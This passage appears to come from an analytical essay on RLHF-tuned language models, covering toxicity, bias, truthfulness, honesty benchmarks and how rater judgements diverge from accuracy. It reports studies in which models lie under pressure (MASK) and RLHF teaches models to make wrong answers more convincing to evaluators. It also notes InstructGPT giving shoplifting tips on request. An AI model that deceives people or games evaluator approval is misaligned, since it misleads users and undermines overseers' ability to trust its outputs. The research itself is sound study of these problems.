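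With no instruction, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had an average toxicity score of 0.231 and InstructGPT 0.234. When the researchers asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation, GPT-3 scored 0.233 and InstructGPT fell to 0.196. When they asked for the most biased and offensive language possible, GPT-3 rose to 0.285 and InstructGPT to 0.400, while the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.512. The paper's headline claim of about 25% fewer toxic outputs applies only to the respectful instruction.

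RLHF seems to have made the models better at following instructions, whether or not the request was harmful. In another example, InstructGPT gave shoplifting tips when asked and did not try to discourage the theft. Ouyang and colleagues chose that prompt to illustrate this behavior but selected the output at random, and they attribute the response to the training priorities. They call this obedience perhaps the models' greatest limitation. OpenAI also warned in its announcement that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse.

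Contractors rated how the three largest models, GPT-3, SFT and InstructGPT, continued 1,729 openings. Like the classifier, they rated InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without it. The SFT model was the least toxic, but contractors liked it least, even though their guidelines told them to prioritize low toxicity whenever all the continuations were plausible.

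In that condition, contractors also gave the SFT model the lowest marks for continuity, meaning how naturally the text followed from the opening. The researchers suspect it often wrote very short or broken continuations. That would likely explain its low toxicity, since a model that writes almost nothing will seldom offend anyone. Raters may have been right to put it last, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have guessed wrong about which model was least toxic.

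Two further tests looked for social bias by comparing how probable a model finds two nearly identical sentences. In Winogender, for example, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs, including one that changes a hard worker's name from Carl to Jerome. The score is the entropy of the model's choice,

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the share of probability that goes to sentence $i$. A model with no preference between the two sentences scores 1 bit, and one that is certain scores 0. An entropy of 0.41 corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8.

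Without instructions, the large GPT-3 had an average entropy of 0.410 on CrowS-Pairs and InstructGPT 0.413, which is no improvement. With the respectful instruction, GPT-3 fell to 0.362 and InstructGPT to 0.243, equivalent to a split of about 96 to 4 between the two sentences in a pair. Lower entropy counts as more bias, so by this measure the instruction made InstructGPT more biased. However, entropy doesn't show which sentence a model prefers, so a model that always chose the sentence that goes against a stereotype would score 0, the same as one that always chose the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern and conclude only that the instructed models seem more certain of their choices.

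### The alignment tax

Researchers call it an alignment tax when training a model to behave as people want makes it worse at other tasks. This is a concern partly because developers may not bother to tune a model if it would lose useful abilities.

DROP shows why such losses can be hard to interpret. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. One question asks which age group in a town was the second largest, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". If the model replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", only 3 of its 12 words match, so on a plain word count this correct answer scores 0.4. A model that has learned to write in full sentences can therefore score lower even if its reading comprehension is no worse.

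Answer style probably accounts for much of the fall in scores in the first table. The large SFT model scored 15.8 on DROP without worked examples, below GPT-3's 27.5. With worked examples, which show what form the answer should take, it scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3.

RLHF did more damage than that. The next table gives scores for GPT-3 and for models trained with RLHF, either without pretraining text (PPO) or with it (PPO-ptx, or InstructGPT). The first three tests use worked examples. SQuAD is another reading test, and BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a reference translation.

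| Test | Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD reading (F1) | 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| | 175 billion | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP reading (F1) | 1.3 billion | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| | 175 billion | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 1.3 billion | 31.4 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| | 175 billion | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| TruthfulQA, question prompt: true | 1.3 billion | 31.2% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
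| | 175 billion | 28.4% | 75.5% | 71.2% |

Mixing in pretraining text restored all or nearly all of the lost performance on SQuAD and most of it on DROP and translation. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every answer that the reward model scored.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute. Even with the penalty at 100 times its usual strength, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did worse than before on SQuAD and DROP, and its reward fell sharply. This makes some sense, because the penalty only compares the two models' outputs on customers' prompts, few of which are reading tests.

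Ouyang and colleagues report that mixing in pretraining text caused no large change in raters' preferences, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "roughly maintains performance on safety and human preferences". The small model's results in the last two rows of the table don't fit that description. RLHF raised the small model's truthfulness from 31.2% to 54.6% without pretraining text, but adding the text erased the whole gain. When the researchers gave the careful instruction and the six samples together, the small model scored 80.7% without pretraining text and 32.2% with it, and the large model scored 94.4% and 61.0%. The human ratings support this for the small model trained with pretraining text, which was the only RLHF model that failed to improve on GPT-3.

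The two small models may be the paper's clearest evidence that human preference doesn't always track truthfulness. They had the same size, demonstrations, rankings and reward model, and raters liked them about equally, but one was nearly twice as likely to answer TruthfulQA's questions truthfully. Pretraining text includes the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, so training the other small model to keep predicting that text may well have brought them back. This explanation is a guess, and some of the gap could be due to chance, since each score comes from a single training run.

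### What TruthfulQA and toxicity scores can measure

A high TruthfulQA score can come from knowing more, avoiding myths or declining to answer, so the second score, for informativeness, matters too. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of invented content that reviews earlier tests, reports that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the questions have appeared in models' training data. This contamination is a serious problem for recent models but much less so for GPT-3, whose pretraining finished before the benchmark existed.

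An answer's style can also reveal whether it is correct. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examined the version of TruthfulQA in which a model picks between a correct and an incorrect answer. A simple classifier that saw only surface features, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opened with a negation, told the two apart 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. InstructGPT wrote its own answers, so this finding doesn't directly undermine its scores. It matters more for later models that developers test by multiple choice, particularly if raters have taught those models to hedge.

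The problems with Perspective API are more basic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes it, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective scores short texts without information about who is speaking to whom, so it can flag a slur that a group has reclaimed and miss hatred that depends on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

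The classifier has also changed without version numbers. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the outputs of every model in HELM, a large public comparison, and the models' ranking changed (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Hartmann and colleagues report that the newer version counts 49% fewer RealToxicityPrompts openings as toxic. Comparing InstructGPT's 0.234 with a score from another year's paper is therefore unreliable, but the comparison with GPT-3 in the same paper should hold. Google will shut the classifier down on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the measurement.

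Agreement between the classifier and the contractors is less reassuring than it looks, because the contractors' guidelines defined toxicity almost exactly as the classifier did, as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". Both mostly measure politeness, so InstructGPT's civil reply to the shoplifter would probably have scored low for toxicity on either.

### Testing honesty separately from accuracy

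Ouyang and colleagues (2022) saw no way to compare what a model says with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) works around this by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood.

Each of their roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first gets a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, for instance while drafting a press statement. It then gets neutral questions about the same fact, three direct ones and, for yes-or-no facts, two indirect ones to check that its answers are consistent. Another language model converts every reply into a definite value, so the statement $S$ made under pressure and the belief $B$ can be compared with each other and with the truth $T$. The model is inaccurate if $B \neq T$, and it has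 lied if $S \neq B$. TruthfulQA compares $S$ with $T$ directly, so a wrong answer could be a mistake or a lie.

In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Among well-known models of the time, Grok 2 from xAI lied in 63.0% of examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 44.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, though newer models may do better or worse. A rising accuracy score is therefore no evidence of rising honesty. The results don't show that training on rankings makes models lie, because the models differed in their makers, data and tuning as well as in computing power. Ren and colleagues attribute the higher honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning.

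Two checks support the method. Hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier reply, its answer matched the verdict in 83.6% of clear cases.

MASK's scoring is lenient in that it doesn't count evasion as a lie. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, refused or shown no settled belief in at least 27%. MASK also leaves out deception by omission.

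Some of the lies counted by Ren and colleagues' benchmark may not be the model's own. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists its six kinds of pressure. One is a request to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, another is a request for disinformation, and a third gives the model the facts privately while encouraging it to tell the user something else. In the first two, the model may be deceiving a later reader on the user's behalf. Ren and colleagues count these cases because the text could plausibly mislead its readers. A rater who judged only how well the model did what the user asked would often have to mark the same reply as a success.

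## Experiments that separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size

The small InstructGPT model and the large GPT-3 differed in both size and tuning, so raters' preferences between them can't separate the two effects. Tuning may have given the small model abilities that GPT-3 lacked, or it may have made the small model more likely to use abilities that GPT-3 also had, perhaps to a greater degree. If tuning only made the model more likely to answer, it may be just as likely to answer when it lacks the information to answer accurately.

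### Where a base model and its tuned version diverge

If tuning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, the base and tuned versions should agree on the words that state facts. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this on Meta's base model Llama-2 7B and the chat version Meta made from it with demonstrations and RLHF. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

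The base model ranked the token chosen by the tuned model first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the two models agreed on the breed's name, weight and length. They disagreed mostly on words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and more at the start of an answer than later.

Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the view that tuning is superficial. I think the percentages understate the change, though.

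In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and the base model only had to continue text that the chat model had already steered. If an early token is "sorry", the rest of the answer is probably a refusal, which a base model can continue well. That one token may therefore largely determine whether the answer is harmless.

### Three examples instead of tuning

The same researchers then tried to turn base models into assistants by prompting alone. Their 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gives three sample questions with answers. The answers restate the question in an engaging way, give a numbered list where one fits, and close with a short summary. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests other steps.

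GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness and factuality. ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 harmful prompts. "Template only" means that the prompt marked where the answer should begin but gave no examples.

| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, tuned (chat) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2 7B, base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 |
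| Llama-2 70B, base, template only | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2 70B, base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2 70B, tuned (chat) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

With only the template, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model lost to a tuned model a tenth of its size, much as GPT-3 lost to the small InstructGPT model. With three examples added, the same base model beat the small tuned model on helpfulness and factuality and nearly matched it on safety. At least for these prompts, the base model already had the ability and needed a clearer indication of what to write. In OpenAI's test, worked examples removed only about half of InstructGPT's advantage over a GPT-3 of equal size. A better prompt might have removed more, but Llama-2 may also be easier to prompt than GPT-3.

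The scores may overstate URIAL's quality, because its sample answers imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were also the judges. The 7B base model scored 3.56 on factuality when given a few plain examples and 4.16 when given URIAL's restyled ones. Fuller examples may lead the model to answer more accurately, or GPT-4 may give polished answers higher scores. People who compared pairs of answers did agree with the GPT-based verdicts 87.8% of the time.

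Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. Developers have since added a lot of training on problems with checkable answers, so the claim that tuning is superficial probably fits a 2023 chatbot better than a recent coding model.

### An ability that only the largest tuned model showed

*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that looks more like a new ability. The researchers showed models five pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "cat" and "cats", and told them that a friend had produced the outputs by following an instruction. The models then had to complete a sentence stating that instruction. The researchers scored each answer by giving it as an instruction to the largest InstructGPT model and measuring how well that model did the task. The table gives average scores over 24 tasks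 for the four model sizes that OpenAI offered.

| Size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Babbage | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Curie | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| DaVinci (largest) | 6.5 | 43.6 |

Instructions written by people scored 66.4. The smaller tuned models had no clear advantage over untuned models of the same size, and two of the three did worse than their untuned counterparts on a second measure, similarity to human-written instructions. The qualities raters liked in small tuned models therefore didn't come with this ability, although all the smaller models scored so low that the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

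The jump at the largest size is harder to interpret. For several tasks, GPT-3's most common completion was "The friend's output was:", which continues the story without stating an instruction. When Honovich and colleagues gave it five examples and asked it to do the next one, it averaged 63% across the tasks, compared with 71% for InstructGPT. GPT-3 could therefore often work out the task but didn't describe it. They gave it no worked examples of describing a task, so tuning may have created that ability or only brought out one GPT-3 already had. They also had to assume that the tuned models OpenAI was selling were the ones in the InstructGPT paper.

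### Adding a small model's tuning to a large base model

A more direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning is to combine the pretraining of a model of one size with the tuning of a model of another. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does this without training a new model, using a method called emulated fine-tuning.

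It needs a large base model, a small base model and the small model's tuned version. For any answer, the difference between the log-probabilities that the two small models give it measures what tuning changed. Adding this difference to the large base model's log-probability gives an estimate of what tuning would have done to the large model:

$$\log \tilde\pi(y\mid x) = \log \pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) + \Big[\log \pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\Big] - \log Z(x)$$

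Here $Z(x)$ rescales the results so the probabilities sum to 1. Swapping "large" and "small" combines a small base model with a large model's tuning.

The bracket can also be interpreted as a reward. A model that perfectly maximised reward minus the KL penalty would multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, or $e^{\beta r}$, and then rescale, so the bracket would equal $\beta r$ plus a constant. One can treat any tuned model as if it arose this way, even if its developers never used a reward model.

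Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the two candidate answers are a terse "Canberra" and a friendly paragraph that says Sydney.

| | Terse and right | Friendly and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Small tuned model | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Large base model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Large base × (small tuned ÷ small base) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| After dividing by $Z = 0.60$ | 0.75 | 0.25 |

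Tuning made the small model three times as likely to give the friendly answer as the terse one. Applying the same shift to the large base model makes it friendlier too, but it still gives the right, terse answer 75% of the time because it started at 90%. The reverse calculation applies the large model's tuning shift to the small base model. Suppose tuning changes the large model's probabilities from 0.90 to 0.80 for the right answer and from 0.10 to 0.20 for the friendly one. Multiplying the small base model's 0.50 and 0.50 by 0.80/0.90 and 0.20/0.10 gives 0.44 and 1.00, so the right answer has a probability of 31% after rescaling.

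No one can list every possible answer to a real prompt, so the researchers approximated the formula by applying it one token at a time. They used three families of models: Llama-1 with Vicuna, its version tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations; Llama-2 with its chat versions; and Falcon with its tuned versions. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large base models had 65, 70 and 180 billion, respectively. For Llama-1, the large tuned model was the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna, the largest available.

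Each combination answered 256 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and separately estimated the chance that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. The researchers rescaled the results so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

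Using a larger base model mostly improved factuality, and using a larger model's tuning mostly improved helpfulness. On average, a large base model with a small model's tuning achieved nearly 70% of the factuality gain from using the large tuned model, and it also gained some helpfulness. A small tuned model could therefore satisfy users fairly well while making many more errors than a large one.

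The helpfulness scores are GPT-4's guesses about a user, so they don't measure what people would have chosen. For factuality, Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 and paid annotators judge whether each of 100 answers contained any error, and the two agreed on only 61%. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and found GPT-4 right in 77%. Even if every shared verdict was correct, this implies that the annotators were right about 70% of the answers and GPT-4 about 91%.

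A small tuned model and the same model combined with a large base model gave similar probabilities at most token positions and very different ones at a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of those few was part of the number, so the larger base model changed a fact in the answer. By contrast, Lin and colleagues had found that tuning changed words such as "However".

The method can also separate two kinds of preference. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-2 7B on rankings for helpfulness and another on rankings for harmlessness, then combined the changes from tuning in varying proportions as the model generated text. Giving more weight to either criterion steadily reduced the other, as expected for requests such as how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Adding the 70-billion-parameter base model improved the trade-offs. A bigger base model can therefore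 ease the conflict between the two criteria, but someone still has to choose how much weight to give each.

### Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported results close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations from GPT-2 and Llama models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They varied the training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, most of it from conversations that users had posted online.

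About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because that figure includes ties, the imitation didn't necessarily win most comparisons. Still, the researchers write that the quality surprised them at first.

Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, and it did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge, factual questions or coding. After broad imitation training, scores on the factual test Natural Questions fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT scored 31%. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding data.

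Part of that decline may come from answer format, as with InstructGPT's scores on DROP. But the imitation models did not improve when the prompt included three worked examples. The measurements below show that they had learned ChatGPT's style very well.

| | Base model | Imitation, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
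| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and the imitation model how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but every difference the imitation model listed was wrong. Gudibande and colleagues think crowd workers without expertise or much time often miss such errors. The researchers had already removed coding prompts because the workers couldn't review them reliably.

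Imitation did help when the training data matched the test. When the researchers trained only on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, accuracy rose to 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 27% for the larger one. The answers were only a few words long, so this training taught the models the right format as well as the right kind of question. The models trained on broad imitation data also became less toxic, because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. A small model can apparently copy style, including caution, much more easily than knowledge.

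### Different tuning data on the same base models

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, ran a broader comparison, tuning Llama models on 12 public instruction sets. They had GPT-4 compare each tuned model's answers to 805 prompts with those of Davinci-003, an OpenAI model. They also tested coding, knowledge (with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and arithmetic (with GSM, a set of school word problems).

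The result for one pair of models closely resembles the InstructGPT result, except that both models were tuned to follow instructions. The smaller model, Tülu 7B, was trained on a mix of human-written data and outputs from OpenAI's models, while the larger was trained only on the human-written part of that mix.

| Llama model | GPT-4 preferred it to Davinci-003 | MMLU | GSM | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
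| 7B, untuned | – | 31.5% | 10.0% | 20.5% |
| 7B, human and model-written data | 48.6% | 44.8% | 25.0% | 29.1% |
| 65B, untuned | – | 58.7% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| 65B, human-written data only | 43.4% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 44.6% |

GPT-4's judgments slightly favoured the small tuned model over the large tuned one, though the large one did far better on knowledge and solved more than twice as many word problems. Even without tuning, the large model beat the small tuned one on all three tests. Eighteen researchers and students judged more of the large tuned model's answers acceptable, meaning on task and free of significant errors.

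A likely reason is that GPT-4 favoured longer and more varied answers. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, its preferences correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. The model trained on worked reasoning raised its GSM score from 14.5% to 40.0% but won only 6.0% of comparisons. The model trained on conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, won 58.1% of comparisons, though its GSM score rose only to 15.0%.

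Tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on all three tests, so it did more than change style. The gains were largest on skills the training data covered and shrank as the base model grew. On MMLU, the same tuning mix added 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters but only 0.5 at 65 billion.

The base model also affected preference. Wang and colleagues tuned four base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on the same data. Pythia won 23.5% of comparisons, OPT 25.9%, Llama 48.6% and Llama-2 57.3%. The Llama models had trained on several times as much text as the other two, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how a base model will affect preference.

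These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't establish whether the same split exists among current ones. Raters probably still prefer almost any tuned model to a much larger untuned one, as they did in 2022, because even Llama 3.1 405B Base ran on into unrelated text. The accuracy gap is harder to predict. Training on checkable problems could narrow it in mathematics and coding but do little for general knowledge.

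### Rewarding accuracy instead of general preference

If the reward determines what tuning improves, a reward for accuracy should produce a more accurate model of the same size. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tested this with short biographies and answers to medical questions. They sampled several answers to each prompt and used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into claims. In one version, an automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia. In the other, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 7B answered it 20 times, and the share of answers that matched the most common one measured its confidence.

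In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average score became the preferred one, with no human ranking. The researchers then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The table gives the results for Llama-2 7B, including the average number of facts per biography.

| Tuning | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Biographies: correct | Medical answers: correct |
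|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for general preference (chat) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| Sample answers for the same task (SFT) | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Reward for agreement with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| Reward for confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

The comparison with SFT is fairer than the one with the chat model, because the chat model is a general assistant while the others were trained on these tasks. The Wikipedia reward cut wrong facts by more than half and increased the number of correct ones. The confidence reward also cut wrong facts but slightly reduced correct ones in biographies.

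The test biographies were of 59 people who weren't in the training set, so the models almost certainly didn't learn the extra correct facts during tuning. They must have made better use of what they had learned in pretraining, partly by leaving out claims they were likely to get wrong. The same automatic checker helped produce the training pairs and score the results, so the researchers also had people check answers from Llama-1 models against Wikipedia. Human-rated accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers.

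Training for accuracy made the model's style worse. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained model less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Some of the biographies also gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Tian and colleagues didn't test which answers people preferred, but a rater who couldn't check the facts might well have chosen the smoother, less accurate one. Accuracy and style are at least partly compatible, because adding the Wikipedia reward to the chat model raised its accuracy on biographies from 74.8% to 83.1%.

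Even when tuning data is accurate, a model's accuracy can depend on which facts it is tuned on. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on questions with correct answers, varying only how well the base model already knew the facts. Models trained on the less familiar half were less accurate on new questions than models trained on the more familiar half, by 7% on MMLU and by 4% and 6% on two other sets.

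Their explanation is that training a model on a fact it has stored only weakly teaches it a shortcut. Asked for an obscure person's occupation, the model learns to attend to the word "occupation" more than to the name, and to give a plausible job such as actor. It then does the same for people whose occupations it could have given correctly. In a simplified simulation, the effect appeared even though every fact had been in the pretraining data. A contractor who carefully writes a true answer about an obscure subject may therefore be training the model to guess.

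## Experiments that check raters' choices against the right answer

A rater's preference for a wrong answer doesn't by itself show whether the rater missed the mistake or noticed it and liked the answer for other reasons. Experiments that compare raters' judgements with an independent check have found that raters miss a large share of errors, especially when an answer sounds confident or is well argued.

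### Confident and cautious answers

Tone is easy to test because researchers can change it with an instruction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions from specifications, and explain how to do things. They added an instruction to some of the prompts and hid it from the raters. One instruction was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the model didn't know the topic. Another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language.

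Crowd workers then judged 1,500 outputs. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, a second marked particular errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. The table shows how often crowd workers and researchers found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
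|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers thought the cautious outputs were the least accurate, but the researchers found them the most accurate. In the assertive outputs, crowd workers reported errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did.

Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowd workers apparently took the hesitant tone as a sign of ignorance. Another result suggests that general impressions affect judgements of factual accuracy. In an earlier round, the researchers included some outputs that answered a different prompt. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than usual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

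The researchers' column is the weaker of the two. The 300 outputs were spread over five conditions, about 60 in each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight errors and could easily be chance. The experts also wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. It is much safer to conclude that crowd workers missed most of the errors in ordinary and assertive outputs than that assertive outputs contain more errors.

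Lack of time probably explains what the crowd workers missed more than lack of evidence or expertise does. The researchers paid £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read a prompt and two outputs, then check each output for seven kinds of error. The tasks didn't need much expertise, and the instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers did no better on statements that misrepresented the prompt, which they had in front of them. They found these in 2.6% of assertive outputs, compared with 19.3% for the researchers.

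Cautious outputs also got the lowest overall scores, and assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68 across the outputs. Some of this preference is reasonable. When Cohere's Command 52B was instructed to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Without the instruction, it gave a recipe for sloe gin, which almost any user would prefer. The instruction made models hesitate even when they could answer, so the experiment can't show how raters would treat a model that hedged only when it was likely to be wrong. But raters who don't check the facts can't tell useful hedging from needless hedging, and will probably give both lower scores.

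Training on such ratings could therefore make models more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways. The effect also depends on what developers tell raters to value. For example, OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, which may have made InstructGPT less assertive.

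### How much a factual error lowers a score

Raters may notice an error and still not care much about it. Hosking and colleagues studied which errors mattered most. One group of crowd workers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, some from models and some written by people, and a separate group gave the outputs overall scores. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score.

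Refusing a reasonable request lowered an output's rating the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. Four types of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so this result provides almost no evidence of how raters weigh harm.

The low weight on factual errors might mean that raters cared less about accuracy than about getting an answer, or that they hadn't noticed the errors. Crowd workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 compared with 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a regression usually gives a noisy measure too little weight. Whether raters missed the errors or cared less about them, a reward model fitted to these scores would penalise a refusal more than a false statement.

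### Approval without accuracy

Hosking and colleagues got confident errors by asking models to sound confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing when the model isn't told to sound convincing.

The researchers used two tasks and models with 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, a version of Llama-2 had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs. Both tasks had a reliable answer key. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each reading question, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

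The researchers first tuned the models on sample answers, then used PPO to raise their reward. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Arena, a public site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule to imitate evaluators' verdicts. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. The rule correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between their verdicts and actual correctness.

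The human evaluation used 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
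|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the higher approval didn't reflect better answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' verdicts ended up less accurate than random guessing.

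These figures also show what happened to correct outputs. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $T$ the share of correct outputs that evaluators accept, and $F$ the share of wrong ones they accept. Then

$$\text{approval} = cT + (1-c)F, \qquad \text{wrong verdicts} = c(1-T) + (1-c)F$$

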